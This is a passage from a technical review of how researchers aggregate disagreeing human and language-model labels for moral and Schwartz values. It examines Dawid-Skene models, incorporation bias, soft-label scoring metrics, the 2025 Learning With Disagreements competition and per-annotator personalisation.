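The worked case took the error rates as given, but researchers seldom know them. The statisticians Dawid and Skene faced this problem in 1979 when, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts, they tried to recover patients' "true response" from recorded answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the usual procedure, which alternates between two steps:

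1. Take the current estimates of the error rates and of how common the value is, and calculate the probability that each text expresses it, as above.
2. Treat those probabilities as provisional truth, and recount how often each annotator says yes when the value is present and when it is absent.

The program repeats the steps until the estimates stop changing. It doesn't need known answers because it can use the pattern of agreement among annotators. Three annotators can answer a yes/no question in eight combinations, and the frequencies of these combinations give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, two error rates for each annotator and the frequency of the value. With only two annotators, there are three numbers for five unknowns, so the answer is undetermined. Even with three annotators, no data are left over to test the assumptions.

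Dawid-Skene works well when a true answer exists and annotators err independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which annotators produced more false negatives than false positives. With three labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. But unlike retail products, which have a correct category, ambiguous posts may have no correct value label.

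Independence means that, once the true answer is known, one annotator's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Medical researchers use similar models to judge diagnostic tests, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the sensitivity of all the tests may depend on how severe the condition is. Implied values are like mild cases. If every annotator tends to overlook them, Dawid-Skene treats their shared "no" as strong evidence that the value is absent, and a language model that correctly identified the value is scored as giving a false positive. The basic method has no term for an item's difficulty, though an extension called GLAD adds one.

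When annotators share mistakes, treating their errors as independent can produce the wrong label. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three annotators where this assumption leads to the wrong label with near-certainty, even with the correct error rates for each annotator. They also prove that adding judges does not always help. In one example, each judge says yes half the time whatever the true answer is, but the judges vote as a bloc when it is yes. Their votes give no information to a rule that assumes independence, however many judges there are, while a rule that accounts for how closely the votes agree makes almost no errors once there are enough judges. The paper studies language models that share training data, but people who learned from the same guidelines can share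 mistakes too.

A good statistical fit is weak evidence that a model's error rates are right. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of how to evaluate tests without a known truth, cites studies in which models with different assumptions about dependence all fitted the data well but gave different error rates.

### A study that ranks models above people

Skorski and Landowska used a variant of Dawid-Skene to compare language models with human annotators on the Twitter, Reddit and news collections, which have more than 250,000 annotations in all. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick a short prompt asking which of the five moral foundations a text expressed. For each language model and collection, they treated the model as another annotator alongside the humans and estimated everyone's error rates together, starting from the weak assumption that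 annotators are right more often than wrong.

Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of how often an annotator marks a foundation that is present and how often the annotator leaves an absent one unmarked. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results averaged over the five foundations and, for the language models, also over all three models.

| Collection | Balanced accuracy, people | Balanced accuracy, models | Missed, people | Missed, models | Falsely marked, people | Falsely marked, models |
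|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 72.2% | 83.7% | 49.5% | 15.5% | 5.8% | 17.1% |
| Twitter | 70.4% | 81.5% | 50.6% | 18.2% | 8.5% | 18.7% |
| News | 63.0% | 81.9% | 58.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

Skorski and Landowska report that, overall, the models missed 19.4% of the foundations present and people missed 52.7%. The rates of false marks were 16.1% for the models and 10.1% for people. They conclude that the models typically rank among the top quarter of annotators and that people systematically overlook moral content. In 38 of the 45 comparisons on single foundations, the language model reached the 75th percentile or higher.

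The results for the combined category of any moral content are much weaker. Reddit had only six coders, so a percentile of 14 means last place out of seven, counting the model. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick both came last, with balanced accuracies of 68% and 62% against a human average of 75%. Claude Sonnet 4 came fourth. On Twitter, the three models ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles. They did best on the combined category in the news, but the lack of negative labels there makes that result unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick also fell below the human average for fairness on Reddit.

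False marks may explain the poor results on Reddit, since a single one is enough to label a text as having moral content. If an annotator falsely marks each foundation 17% of the time and these errors are independent, 61% of texts with no moral content will be labeled as having some. At the human rate of about 6%, the figure is 27%.

### The same model under another rule

A few months earlier, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) had scored Claude Sonnet 4 on the same Reddit collection with the any-mark rule. The table compares how often the model missed each foundation in the two papers.

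| Foundation | Missed, any-mark rule | Missed, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| Authority | 57.3% | 16.5% |
| Loyalty | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Fairness | 49.3% | 12.3% |
| Care | 31.6% | 5.3% |

They inferred from the first set of figures that language models systematically under-detect moral content. The papers may have used different prompts, but that probably isn't the main reason their figures differ, because a prompt designed to make Claude find more foundations only reduced its miss rate on sanctity to 60.5%. The worked case shows that the any-mark rule can count misses against even a flawless model. Dawid-Skene's figures may also be wrong, because its estimates depend on assumptions of their own.

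### Skill or a lower threshold

Annotators who apply a label at the slightest hint of morality will miss few cases, whether or not they read well. The human coders had reason to label more cautiously than the language models, because the guidelines for the Twitter collection warned them against "unfounded speculation about authorial intent", while the models' prompt only asked whether each foundation was expressed.

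Signal detection theory, which studies how observers tell signals from noise, offers a rough way to separate skill from threshold. Suppose each reader forms an impression of how strongly a text expresses a value and marks the value once the impression is strong enough. Suppose also that these impressions follow bell curves of equal width for texts with and without the value. Under these assumptions, if the Reddit coders had marked falsely as often as the language models did, they would have missed about 26% of the foundations instead of 49.5%, and the Twitter annotators would have missed about 32% instead of 50.6%. A lower threshold could therefore account for about two-thirds of the gap in misses on Reddit and somewhat more than half on Twitter. It can't account for the gap on news, where the crowdworkers both missed more and marked falsely more often than the models did.

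Balanced accuracy also favours a low threshold when a value is fairly uncommon, because it gives the few texts with the value as much weight as the many without it. Claude missed 7.2% of the tweets that expressed care and wrongly marked 35.8% of the rest as expressing it. The average annotator missed 50.3% and wrongly marked 6.9%. Claude therefore has the higher balanced accuracy, 78% against 71%. But if 30% of tweets express care, Claude mislabels about 27% of all tweets and the average annotator about 20%. Claude would make fewer mistakes than the average annotator only if more than 40% of tweets expressed care.

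Evidence from a related task suggests why language models apply labels so freely. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), two research assistants reviewed passages that models had called moralising but most human annotators had not. Many models had reacted to words such as "duty" or "responsibility" even where the writer used them descriptively or inside a quotation.

Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, an article about Landowska's research, defends this sensitivity on the grounds that a content filter that sometimes flags harmless posts is safer than one that overlooks threats. This may be right for moderation, but it depends on missed threats doing more harm than false flags. Researchers who want to know which values a text expresses have no reason to prefer false positives to misses.

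### A reference that includes the model

Skorski and Landowska fitted each language model as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the truth they scored it against. In the worked case, one of three people says yes, and the probability that the value is present is 54%. Adding a language model with an estimated miss rate of 10% and false-mark rate of 15% raises that probability to 88% if the model's answer is yes and lowers it to 12% if the answer is no. On texts that divide people, the language model's answer can largely determine the reference label.

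Dawid-Skene also estimates people's error rates against a reference that includes their own labels, so the circularity isn't unique to the language model. But the model labelled every text, whereas the average annotator in the Twitter collection labelled about a seventh of the tweets. Most news passages have no more than one human label, so the language model provides half or more of the votes on them. Two votes on a text are too few to determine the error rates, so the estimates depend on the remaining passages and the starting assumptions.

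*CROWDLAB* (2022) lists adding a program as an extra annotator among the standard ways to rate the quality of human annotators. This is less suitable when the program is itself being evaluated. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion incorporation bias, and they avoid it by leaving the test under evaluation out of the reference, as *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes. Skorski and Landowska could similarly estimate the true labels from people alone. To rank people and models fairly, they would also have to leave each person out of the reference in turn.

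Some clusters of annotators in the Twitter collection labeled no tweets in common, so Ren and colleagues argue that researchers cannot put everyone's ability and every tweet's difficulty on one scale. A language model that labels all the tweets connects the clusters, but how annotators from different clusters rank against each other then depends partly on the model's answers.

### One truth per text

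The miss rate of 52.7% is accurate only if the foundation was actually present whenever a miss was counted. If half of all careful readers see loyalty in a tweet and half do not, Dawid-Skene still treats one half as mistaken. Ren and colleagues' success in predicting individual labels suggests that some of these supposed misses are lasting differences in how people read the text. If so, part of the models' advantage over people comes from matching whichever reading the method selected.

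Scoring against one combined answer can also change which model looks best. Ren and colleagues' most detailed model was the best at predicting individual labels, but it did substantially worse than the simpler ones against aggregated labels. This was partly because they averaged the predicted answers of all 23 annotators, including people who had never seen tweets on the topic.

### The expert check

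Skorski and Landowska's best reply to the charge of over-marking is an expert review. They showed an independent specialist a sample of posts in which the AI had found substantially more moral content than people had, and the specialist sided with the AI in the vast majority of cases. This is real evidence that people overlook moral content. For example, no annotator had marked any foundation in a comment urging someone to report the theft of a cat to the police, although it is easy to see concern for the animal there.

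Another of their examples is less convincing. A comment condemns a breach of confidence involving a therapist as immoral and disrespectful. The human labels contain no foundation, whereas Claude marked all five, including sanctity because the writer treats confidentiality as sacred. The coders may still have recognised the moral judgement. The Reddit collection has a separate category, "thin morality", for moral judgements that fit no particular foundation, and the researchers' earlier paper counted such cases as having none. An expert who asks whether a label is defensible will accept more of Claude's answers than one who asks whether the text clearly expresses the foundation.

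The expert also saw only posts where the AI had found more than people, not posts where people had found more than the AI. In medical research, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* advises against rechecking only the cases on which two tests disagree, because this gives biased estimates. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* reports that rechecks of samples flagged only by a new test generally favoured the new test, while rechecks of samples flagged only by the standard methods more often favoured those methods. Rechecking just one of these groups would have given a one-sided result.

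Checking every disagreement between people and models would still miss the mistakes they share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed cases where GPT-4o and o3-mini differed from the human labels and found that the annotators were often wrong. Correcting for this would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%, but the paper calls that conclusion premature because nobody had rechecked the cases where the model and the annotators agreed.

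A fairer design has the same reviewers judge both the model and the human labels. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which covers tasks such as marking propaganda techniques in a text, reviewers accepted 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of a smaller sample of human ones, so the two were about equally good by this test. But the accepted model annotations shared only 24% of their characters with human annotations, which means the models and humans were finding different things.

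### A later test

Developers have since replaced all three language models that Skorski and Landowska tested. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, used the same three collections. They trained a fairly small language model on human labels and compared it with MoVA, a system that prompts a large language model without such training. They measured ROC AUC, which depends on how well a program ranks texts and not on where it sets its threshold.

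| Collection | Prompted system | Model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.68 | 0.83 |

The choice of threshold can't explain the prompted system's shortfall. The human labels contain a pattern that the trained model can learn but the prompted system does not reproduce. Some of that pattern may come from the habits of particular annotators rather than from the texts. On five other datasets that it had not seen, the trained model lost most of its advantage, and the prompted system equalled or beat it on three.

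## Scoring against the spread of labels and against individual people

Researchers can score a model without combining the labels into one answer. They can compare its prediction of how annotators will divide with the actual split, or they can have it predict each annotator's label and score each prediction separately. Both approaches keep the minority readings that a majority vote discards. They can also rank models differently from majority scoring, and not always for good reasons.

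### Two predictions for one argument

Suppose two models predict how readers will label the multi-party argument. Five of the ten invented annotators chose universalism for it, three chose achievement and two chose security. Model A gives universalism a probability of 1. Model B gives universalism 0.35, achievement 0.45 and security 0.20. Majority scoring marks A right and B wrong, because B gives achievement the highest probability. But B's probabilities are much closer to the annotators' actual split of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

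Cross-entropy is the oldest way to compare a predicted spread with an actual one:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of annotators × ln of the predicted probability)

B's cross-entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.35 + 0.3 ln 0.45 + 0.2 ln 0.20), or 1.09. A's is infinite because A gave no probability to answers that half the annotators chose. Programs usually replace zeros with a tiny number, but then A's score depends on that number. If A gave each of the nine other values 0.01, its cross-entropy would be 2.35. At 0.001 each, it would be 3.46, although the two predictions hardly differ.

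Even a model that predicted the exact shares would score 1.03 on this argument and 0 on a unanimous text. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a report on an earlier competition in predicting disagreement, points out that the lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how much the annotators disagree. Averages from different datasets are therefore not comparable. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence avoids this by subtracting the lowest possible value, which leaves B with 0.06.

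Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. For A that is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0, and for B it is 0.15 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.30. Half the distance is the share of votes that would have to change to make the prediction exact, which is 50% for A and 15% for B. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports this measure alongside the soft Brier score, which squares the differences before adding them, so large errors count for more. A's Brier score is 0.38 and B's is 0.045.

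Soft F1 adapts the F1 score to shares. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) based it on fuzzy sets, in which membership can be partial. In the usual version, the overlap for each value is the smaller of its predicted and actual shares. Precision is the total overlap divided by the total of the predicted shares, and recall is the total overlap divided by the total of the actual shares. B's overlap is 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.85, and A's is 0.50. When each annotator chooses one value, both totals are 1, so soft F1 equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance and adds no information. The two measures give different information only when annotators can choose several values.

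Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the answers are. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by one of the teams in the 2025 competition described below, explains it as the least work needed to turn one spread into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Suppose every annotator rates a text 5 out of 5 for tradition. A model that predicts 4 and a model that predicts 1 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, the maximum, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4.

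Unlike ratings, values have no natural order, so researchers could instead count the steps between them around Schwartz's circle. Universalism is four steps from both achievement and security, so A would score 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 and B would score 0.15 × 4 = 0.6.

| Prediction | Majority answer | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Soft F1 | Wasserstein, in steps around the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | infinite | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
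| Model B | wrong | 1.09 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| The exact shares | right | 1.03 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The circle can produce odd results, though. A model that put everything on hedonism, which nobody chose, would score 2.4, the same as one that put everything on achievement, which three people chose. This is because hedonism lies between the annotators' answers. *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses a table of similarities between labels to give partial credit for a wrong label that is close in meaning. This seems fair to a model that answers "benevolence" where people said "universalism", but it would make the score less informative for researchers who want to know whether the model can tell those two values apart.

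A study by researchers at MBZUAI and the University of Melbourne, described in MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), gives some evidence on which measure best matches people's own idea of a good prediction. Practising lawyers compared the outputs of differently trained models on real requests for legal help, and the researchers checked which measure's ranking of the training methods was closest to the lawyers'. A version of soft F1 that pools all the texts did well. The study also found that scores based on Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of cross-entropy, can be misleadingly high. In the running example, subtracting the divergence from 1 gives A a score of 0.69 and B 0.98, so B looks nearly perfect even though it puts the wrong value first. The lawyers' rankings cover a single private dataset, and it is unclear whether readers of value-laden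 texts would judge the same way.

### Predicting disagreement everywhere

A model can score well on contested texts even if its predictions don't depend on the text. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with unstated premises, gives the example of a model that predicts about 0.5 for every yes/no question. Its Manhattan distance is 0.2 on a text that divides people six to four and 1.0 on a unanimous text, but an average over a dataset with many contested texts would hide the larger error. The paper therefore adds measures of whether the model ranks contested texts above undisputed ones.

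In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested something similar on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 people's judgements of whether one follows from the other. He trained a small language model in three ways: on majority labels, on the share of people who gave each answer, and on majority labels with "smoothing", which shifts a fixed amount of probability to the other answers on every text. Smoothing needs no information about who disagreed. Entropy correlation, one of his metrics, measures whether the model is least certain about the texts that divide people most. The smoothing row in the table gives the best of five settings for each metric.

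| Trained on | Accuracy against the majority | KL divergence (lower is better) | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Majority labels with smoothing | 0.775 | 0.175 | 0.489 |
| Shares from 100 annotators | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Majority scoring barely distinguishes the three models. KL divergence does, but smoothing closes more than half of the gap just by making the model less confident about everything. Only entropy correlation clearly shows that the model trained on shares has learned which texts people disagree about. Researchers who want to know whether a model can spot an ambiguous appeal to a value should therefore report a measure like entropy correlation as well as an average distance.

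### When annotators mark several values

Soft labels lose information when annotators can mark more than one value. Suppose ten annotators read two texts and mark universalism, achievement, both or neither.

| | First five annotators | Other five annotators | Share for universalism | Share for achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | universalism | achievement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Text 2 | both | neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

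The soft labels are identical, but the annotators disagree about different things. Annotators of the first text each see one value but disagree about which it is, while those of the second disagree about whether the text expresses any value at all, perhaps because half of them apply a stricter threshold. A model that answers "both" matches nobody's full answer on the first text and half the annotators' full answer on the second. A model that answers only "universalism" matches half the annotators on the first text and nobody on the second.

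The organisers of the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition adapted Manhattan distance to such data by calculating it for each label and averaging the results. Leonardelli and colleagues describe their measures as also capturing which labels occur together. The per-annotator measure can do this, because a perfect score requires predicting each person's full set of labels. But the averaged Manhattan distance uses only the share of annotators who chose each label, so it gives any prediction the same score on both texts above.

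Researchers can keep this information by recording the share of annotators who chose each combination of values. With two values there are four combinations, but with ten there are 1,024, and a handful of annotators would leave nearly all of them empty. It is more practical to publish each annotator's full answer, so that others can calculate whatever they need.

### Three labels make a poor target

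So far the example has assumed that the ten annotators represent everyone who might read the text. Suppose instead that a large population divides in the same proportions, but researchers ask only three people, or one. The table shows each prediction's average score over all possible samples.

| Prediction | Manhattan, whole population | Manhattan, three people | Manhattan, one person | Brier, whole population | Brier, three people | Brier, one person |
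|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact shares | 0 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Model A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

With three annotators, a model that matches the population's label distribution exactly still has an average Manhattan distance of 0.66, and its advantage over B shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. With one annotator, A scores better than both. Manhattan distance then depends only on how much probability the model gave to the one label in the data, so a model does best on average by putting all its probability on the most popular value.

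This bias does not disappear completely with three annotators. A model that predicted two-thirds universalism, one-third achievement and no security would average 0.645, slightly better than the exact shares. Developers who use Manhattan distance to choose models on data with few labels per item may therefore favour models that ignore small minorities. The Brier score avoids this problem because sampling adds the same amount to every model's average, so their order stays the same. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to score better by reporting anything other than the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is also proper, but its infinite penalties make it awkward to use.

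Kohli also measured how many labels per text a model needs for training. He drew random subsets of the 100 annotators, trained models on the share of each subset that gave each answer, and tested them against the shares from all 100. Ten labels per text gave 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 labels gave, but entropy correlation needed between 20 and 50. A few people are enough to estimate the share of the most common answer, but estimating the size of small minorities takes many more. The task had three possible answers, and he does not expect the exact numbers to apply elsewhere.

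Researchers may need still more annotators if they want to study who gave which label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated comparisons between models, as the studies of labelling budgets did, but also modelled how each rater behaves across texts. This raised the best number of raters per text from 40 to 100 for a dataset on chatbot safety, and from 9 to 20 for one on toxicity. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), however, finds that about 20 annotators per text are enough to estimate how polarised groups of annotators are, and that adding more helps little. Both papers' figures are well above the three labels per argument in ValueEval and the two per text in the Russian study.

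### Scoring one person at a time

A soft label records how many people chose each value but not who they were. Scoring per annotator also accounts for who chose which value. The model receives a text and some information about a particular annotator, predicts that person's label, and is scored on each prediction.

On the multi-party argument, a model that predicts universalism for everyone is right about five of the ten annotators. Even a model that knows the exact share of each label can't do better unless it also knows something about the individuals. If it has seen that three of the annotators often label texts "achievement", it might predict their answers correctly too and reach eight out of ten.

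The marks still need averaging, and the score depends on how this is done. Suppose Ana labelled 900 texts and Ben 100, and a model predicts 90% of Ana's labels and 50% of Ben's. Its accuracy is 86% over all labels but 70% when averaged over the two people. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *PERSEVAL*, recommend reporting both figures, along with averages over texts and over groups such as age or nationality, so that good results for prolific annotators don't hide poor ones for the others.

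Annotators supply a system's training data, and users are the people whose labels it has to predict once it is in use. Many evaluations test on the same people whose labels trained the model, but a product has no training labels from a new customer. Lo and colleagues kept the two groups separate on five datasets of irony, abuse and chatbot safety. In some tests the model was given only a new user's demographic traits, and in others it was also given a few of that user's labels.

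Personal information improved scores on some tasks but not others. On irony in unseen texts, a fine-tuned model without any personal information had an F1 of 0.555, and every personalised version scored slightly lower. On chatbot safety, giving the model the user's identity and a few of their labels raised F1 from 0.340 to 0.434. Researchers therefore cannot assume that personal information will help with values.

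### The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition

The largest recent comparison of both approaches is the third Learning With Disagreements competition, for which 15 teams submitted predictions. In Task A they predicted the spread of labels for each text, and in Task B the label each annotator gave. Leonardelli and colleagues chose four datasets:

- Sarcasm: about 7,000 responses in imagined conversations, rated from 1 to 6 by four to six people each.
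- Irony: about 18,800 short exchanges in nine languages, with yes/no labels from about five people each.
- Paraphrase: 500 pairs of questions, rated from −5 to 5 by the same four people.
- Inference: the 500 items from VariErr, where annotators could choose more than one of three labels.

None of the datasets concerns values, so the results say more about the methods than about how well models recognise values.

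The organisers dropped cross-entropy, which was used in earlier editions, because later work found that it behaves counterintuitively. For Task A they used Wasserstein distance on the two rating scales and Manhattan distance on the other two datasets. For Task B they used the share of wrong predictions, or, for ratings, the average error as a fraction of the scale. The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that gives the same answer for every text. That answer is the most frequent spread of labels in the training data for Task A, and the most frequent label for Task B. Lower figures are better.

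| Dataset | Task A, best team | Task A, baseline | Task B, best team | Task B, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The results were most discouraging for irony, where the best system predicted 71.1% of individual labels correctly, compared with 68.4% for predicting the most common label every time. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. The best predictions of the spread of labels were off by 21 percentage points on average. This is half the Manhattan distance, which counts each error on a yes/no question twice. Part of this error must come from the target spread itself, since each text has only about five labels.

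The teams did much better on paraphrase and inference. In paraphrase, the best system's typical error on an individual rating was 0.8 points on the scale from −5 to 5, compared with 3.6 for the baseline. But these datasets have only four annotators, who labelled everything, so systems could learn each person's habits from many examples. The three leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations. An explanation of the label a system has to predict would reveal much of the answer, so these results may not carry over to texts without explanations.

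The Opt-ICL system came first overall on both tasks. Its creators further trained a large language model on more than 40 other datasets rich in disagreement, then prompted it with as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. In their tests, including these labels greatly improved predictions on all four datasets, while demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, did get better results by including nationality and ethnicity. The three best systems all produced their Task A answers by predicting each annotator's labels and combining the predictions, which suggests that modelling individuals can be a good way to predict the spread.

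All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition shows how well systems predict known annotators' labels on new texts, but not how well they would predict new annotators' labels.

### How 1,079 people read the same kind of posts

Epstein and colleagues applied per-annotator scoring to values. They collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to remove incomprehensible posts and include more that were likely to express rare values. Then 1,079 other Americans each rated 30 posts for Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6, producing 32,370 sets of ratings on 5,211 posts. Annotators first had to complete a short training and pass a test on four clear examples, so their remaining disagreement was not simply due to a lack of instruction.

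However, the form may have increased disagreement. To save time, annotators first marked which broad groups of values were present, then rated the narrower values only within those groups. An annotator who did not mark a group therefore gave every value in it a zero.

The annotators could also explain their ratings, and some explanations show how two readers can focus on different things. One post was about an American football player who publicly thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One annotator thought it expressed caring and dependability, because people should thank those who inspire them. Another thought it expressed achievement, because they read it as a story about the player's success. Epstein and colleagues report similar differences over a post about a solar storm. One reader saw concern for others in the decision to share a warning, while another thought of the beauty of the northern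 lights and saw humility and a love of nature.

The researchers compared two sets of ratings for a post by ranking the 19 values in each set by strength and correlating the ranks. They compared each person this way with other individuals, with the average of the other raters, and with three models. The first model was GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The second was GPT-4o fine-tuned on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people had agreed most. The third adjusted the second model's predictions to the individual.

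| What the researchers compared with a person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| The personalised model | 0.334 |

The unmodified model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. After fine-tuning, it agreed with them about as well as the average of eight or more other people did. A model can surpass a single human rater without capturing how any particular person judges, because it has learned from averages.

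To build the personalised model, the researchers first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values. They looked for the main patterns in how these people differed and chose the 25 questions, each pairing a post with a value, that best revealed those patterns. All 1,079 annotators answered these questions, such as how far a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays expressed hedonism. For each value, a separate statistical model (a random forest) then combined a person's 25 answers with the fine-tuned model's predictions.

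Personalising raised the correlation by 0.040, compared with 0.129 from fine-tuning. Some of this smaller gain may come from a better estimate of the average reader, because the forests learned from individual ratings of 3,000 posts, five times as many posts as GPT-4o saw in fine-tuning. The researchers do not compare them with forests that lack the 25 answers. The test posts were new, but the training data included the same people's ratings of other posts. As in the 2025 competition, it is therefore unclear how well the method would work for a stranger who had answered only the 25 questions.

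Other results support the view that the disagreement reflects lasting differences between readers. Annotators' own values predicted their labels for 8 of the 19 values: achievement, both kinds of security, dominance, resources, stimulation, and self-direction in thought and in action. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 19 tests at the usual threshold. None of the eight concerns the welfare of others. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely than other annotators to see six of the values, including hedonism and humility. Personalising helped Republicans and men somewhat more than others.

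### Why the correlations are so low

Epstein and colleagues call rank correlation an extremely conservative measure and advise against reading the figures as absolute measures of quality. Most posts express few values, so most of the 19 ratings are zeros. If a reader changes one rating from 0 to 1, that value then ranks above all the values still at zero, which can change the correlation a great deal.

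In the extreme case, Ana rates a post 1 for caring, Ben rates it 1 for dependability, and each rates the other 18 values 0. They agree on 17 of the 19 values and differ by one point on each of two neighbouring values, but their correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. If both had rated every value 0, they would have agreed completely, but the correlation would be undefined because their ratings don't vary. The researchers leave such cases out, so the average omits some cases of perfect agreement.

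Rank correlation was still a reasonable choice, because it ignores differences in how people use the scale. If Ben rates everything a point higher than Ana does, their ranks are the same. A habit of giving everything high ratings therefore can't explain the gain from personalising, although a habit of seeing one particular value everywhere still could. But rank correlation also ignores how close values are on Schwartz's circle, so confusing caring with dependability counts as much as confusing it with dominance.

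For a measure that is easier to interpret, the researchers also calculated how far ratings fell from the consensus on the scale from 0 to 6. The fine-tuned model was off by an average of 0.76 points, and an individual person by 1.11. People differed most from the consensus on caring and humility (1.62 points each) and least on personal security (0.41). As with raw agreement, the low figure for personal security may only reflect how rare the value is. Its average rating was about 0.2 on posts that the researchers had not selected for it.

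### Calibration across value groups

A model is calibrated if, among texts where it predicts a 70% chance of "yes", about 70% of the labels are "yes", and likewise for other probabilities. The standard calibration test is unsuitable when people disagree, because it checks the model's confidence against the majority label. If 62 of 100 people give an answer and the model predicts 62% for it, the model counts as underconfident. In Kohli's experiment, the model trained on majority labels had an error of 0.036 on this test, compared with 0.098 for the model trained on the share of people giving each answer. Measured against the actual shares, the errors were 0.090 for the majority-label model and 0.031 for the model trained on shares.

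A model can also be calibrated on average but wrong for every group of readers. Suppose 90% of readers who prize success say a text expresses achievement, and 50% of an equally large group who don't prize success say the same. A prediction of 70% is right overall but 20 points off for each group. Calibration within each group is called multicalibration.

*Labels have Human Values* tries to do this for groups defined by values. Its main test uses ValuePrism, a collection of situations with labels for whether a given value supports or opposes the action described. The researchers grouped the labels by the Schwartz values that GPT-4o found in the accompanying rationales, and trained a model to learn a separate adjustment for each group. The groups therefore consist of labels, not people. Because the labels record support or opposition, the study tests how well the model predicts verdicts, not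 how well it recognizes values.

The researchers measured calibration by fitting a line for each group between predicted and actual rates. A perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The average line had a slope of 0.98 and an intercept of 0.02 for their model, 0.53 and 0.31 for a model that ignored the groups, and 0.40 and 0.42 for a model trained on majority labels. The table gives examples calculated from these lines.

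| Model | Actual rate when it predicts 10% | Actual rate when it predicts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| With value groups | 12% | 90% |
| Without groups | 36% | 79% |
| Trained on majority labels | 46% | 78% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison gives the new model an advantage. The researchers gave it the value group for each test label, which they derived from the rationale for that same label, while the other two models saw only the situation. Knowing that a rationale is about security, for example, suggests what the label will be. In practice, a system would have to be told which values to consider or find out some other way.

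A model can be well calibrated for groups and still predict the minority labels on each text poorly. On a dataset of offensive posts, researchers grouped annotators by age, gender and region. Calibration improved, but the model predicted minority labels worse than the model without groups (0.26 compared with 0.31, where 1 is best). The researchers suggest that these traits were too coarse and that the model averaged over quite different people.

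The same method could test value recognition directly. Epstein and colleagues measured their annotators' own values, so researchers could group the annotators by how much they prize achievement and check whether a model's predicted achievement ratings are accurate in each group. People who prize achievement see it more often, so a single prediction for everyone should be too low for them and too high for the others.

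### When a system has to give one answer

Many systems have to give a single answer. A content filter either removes a post or leaves it up, and a database label is often one word. Soft scores can mislead someone choosing a model for such a system. Model B has by far the better Manhattan distance, but if it has to name one value, it will output "achievement", which is wrong for seven of the ten annotators. Soft scores evaluate the probabilities but not the rule that turns them into a decision, as *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) points out about cross-entropy. Researchers should therefore score the final answer as well.

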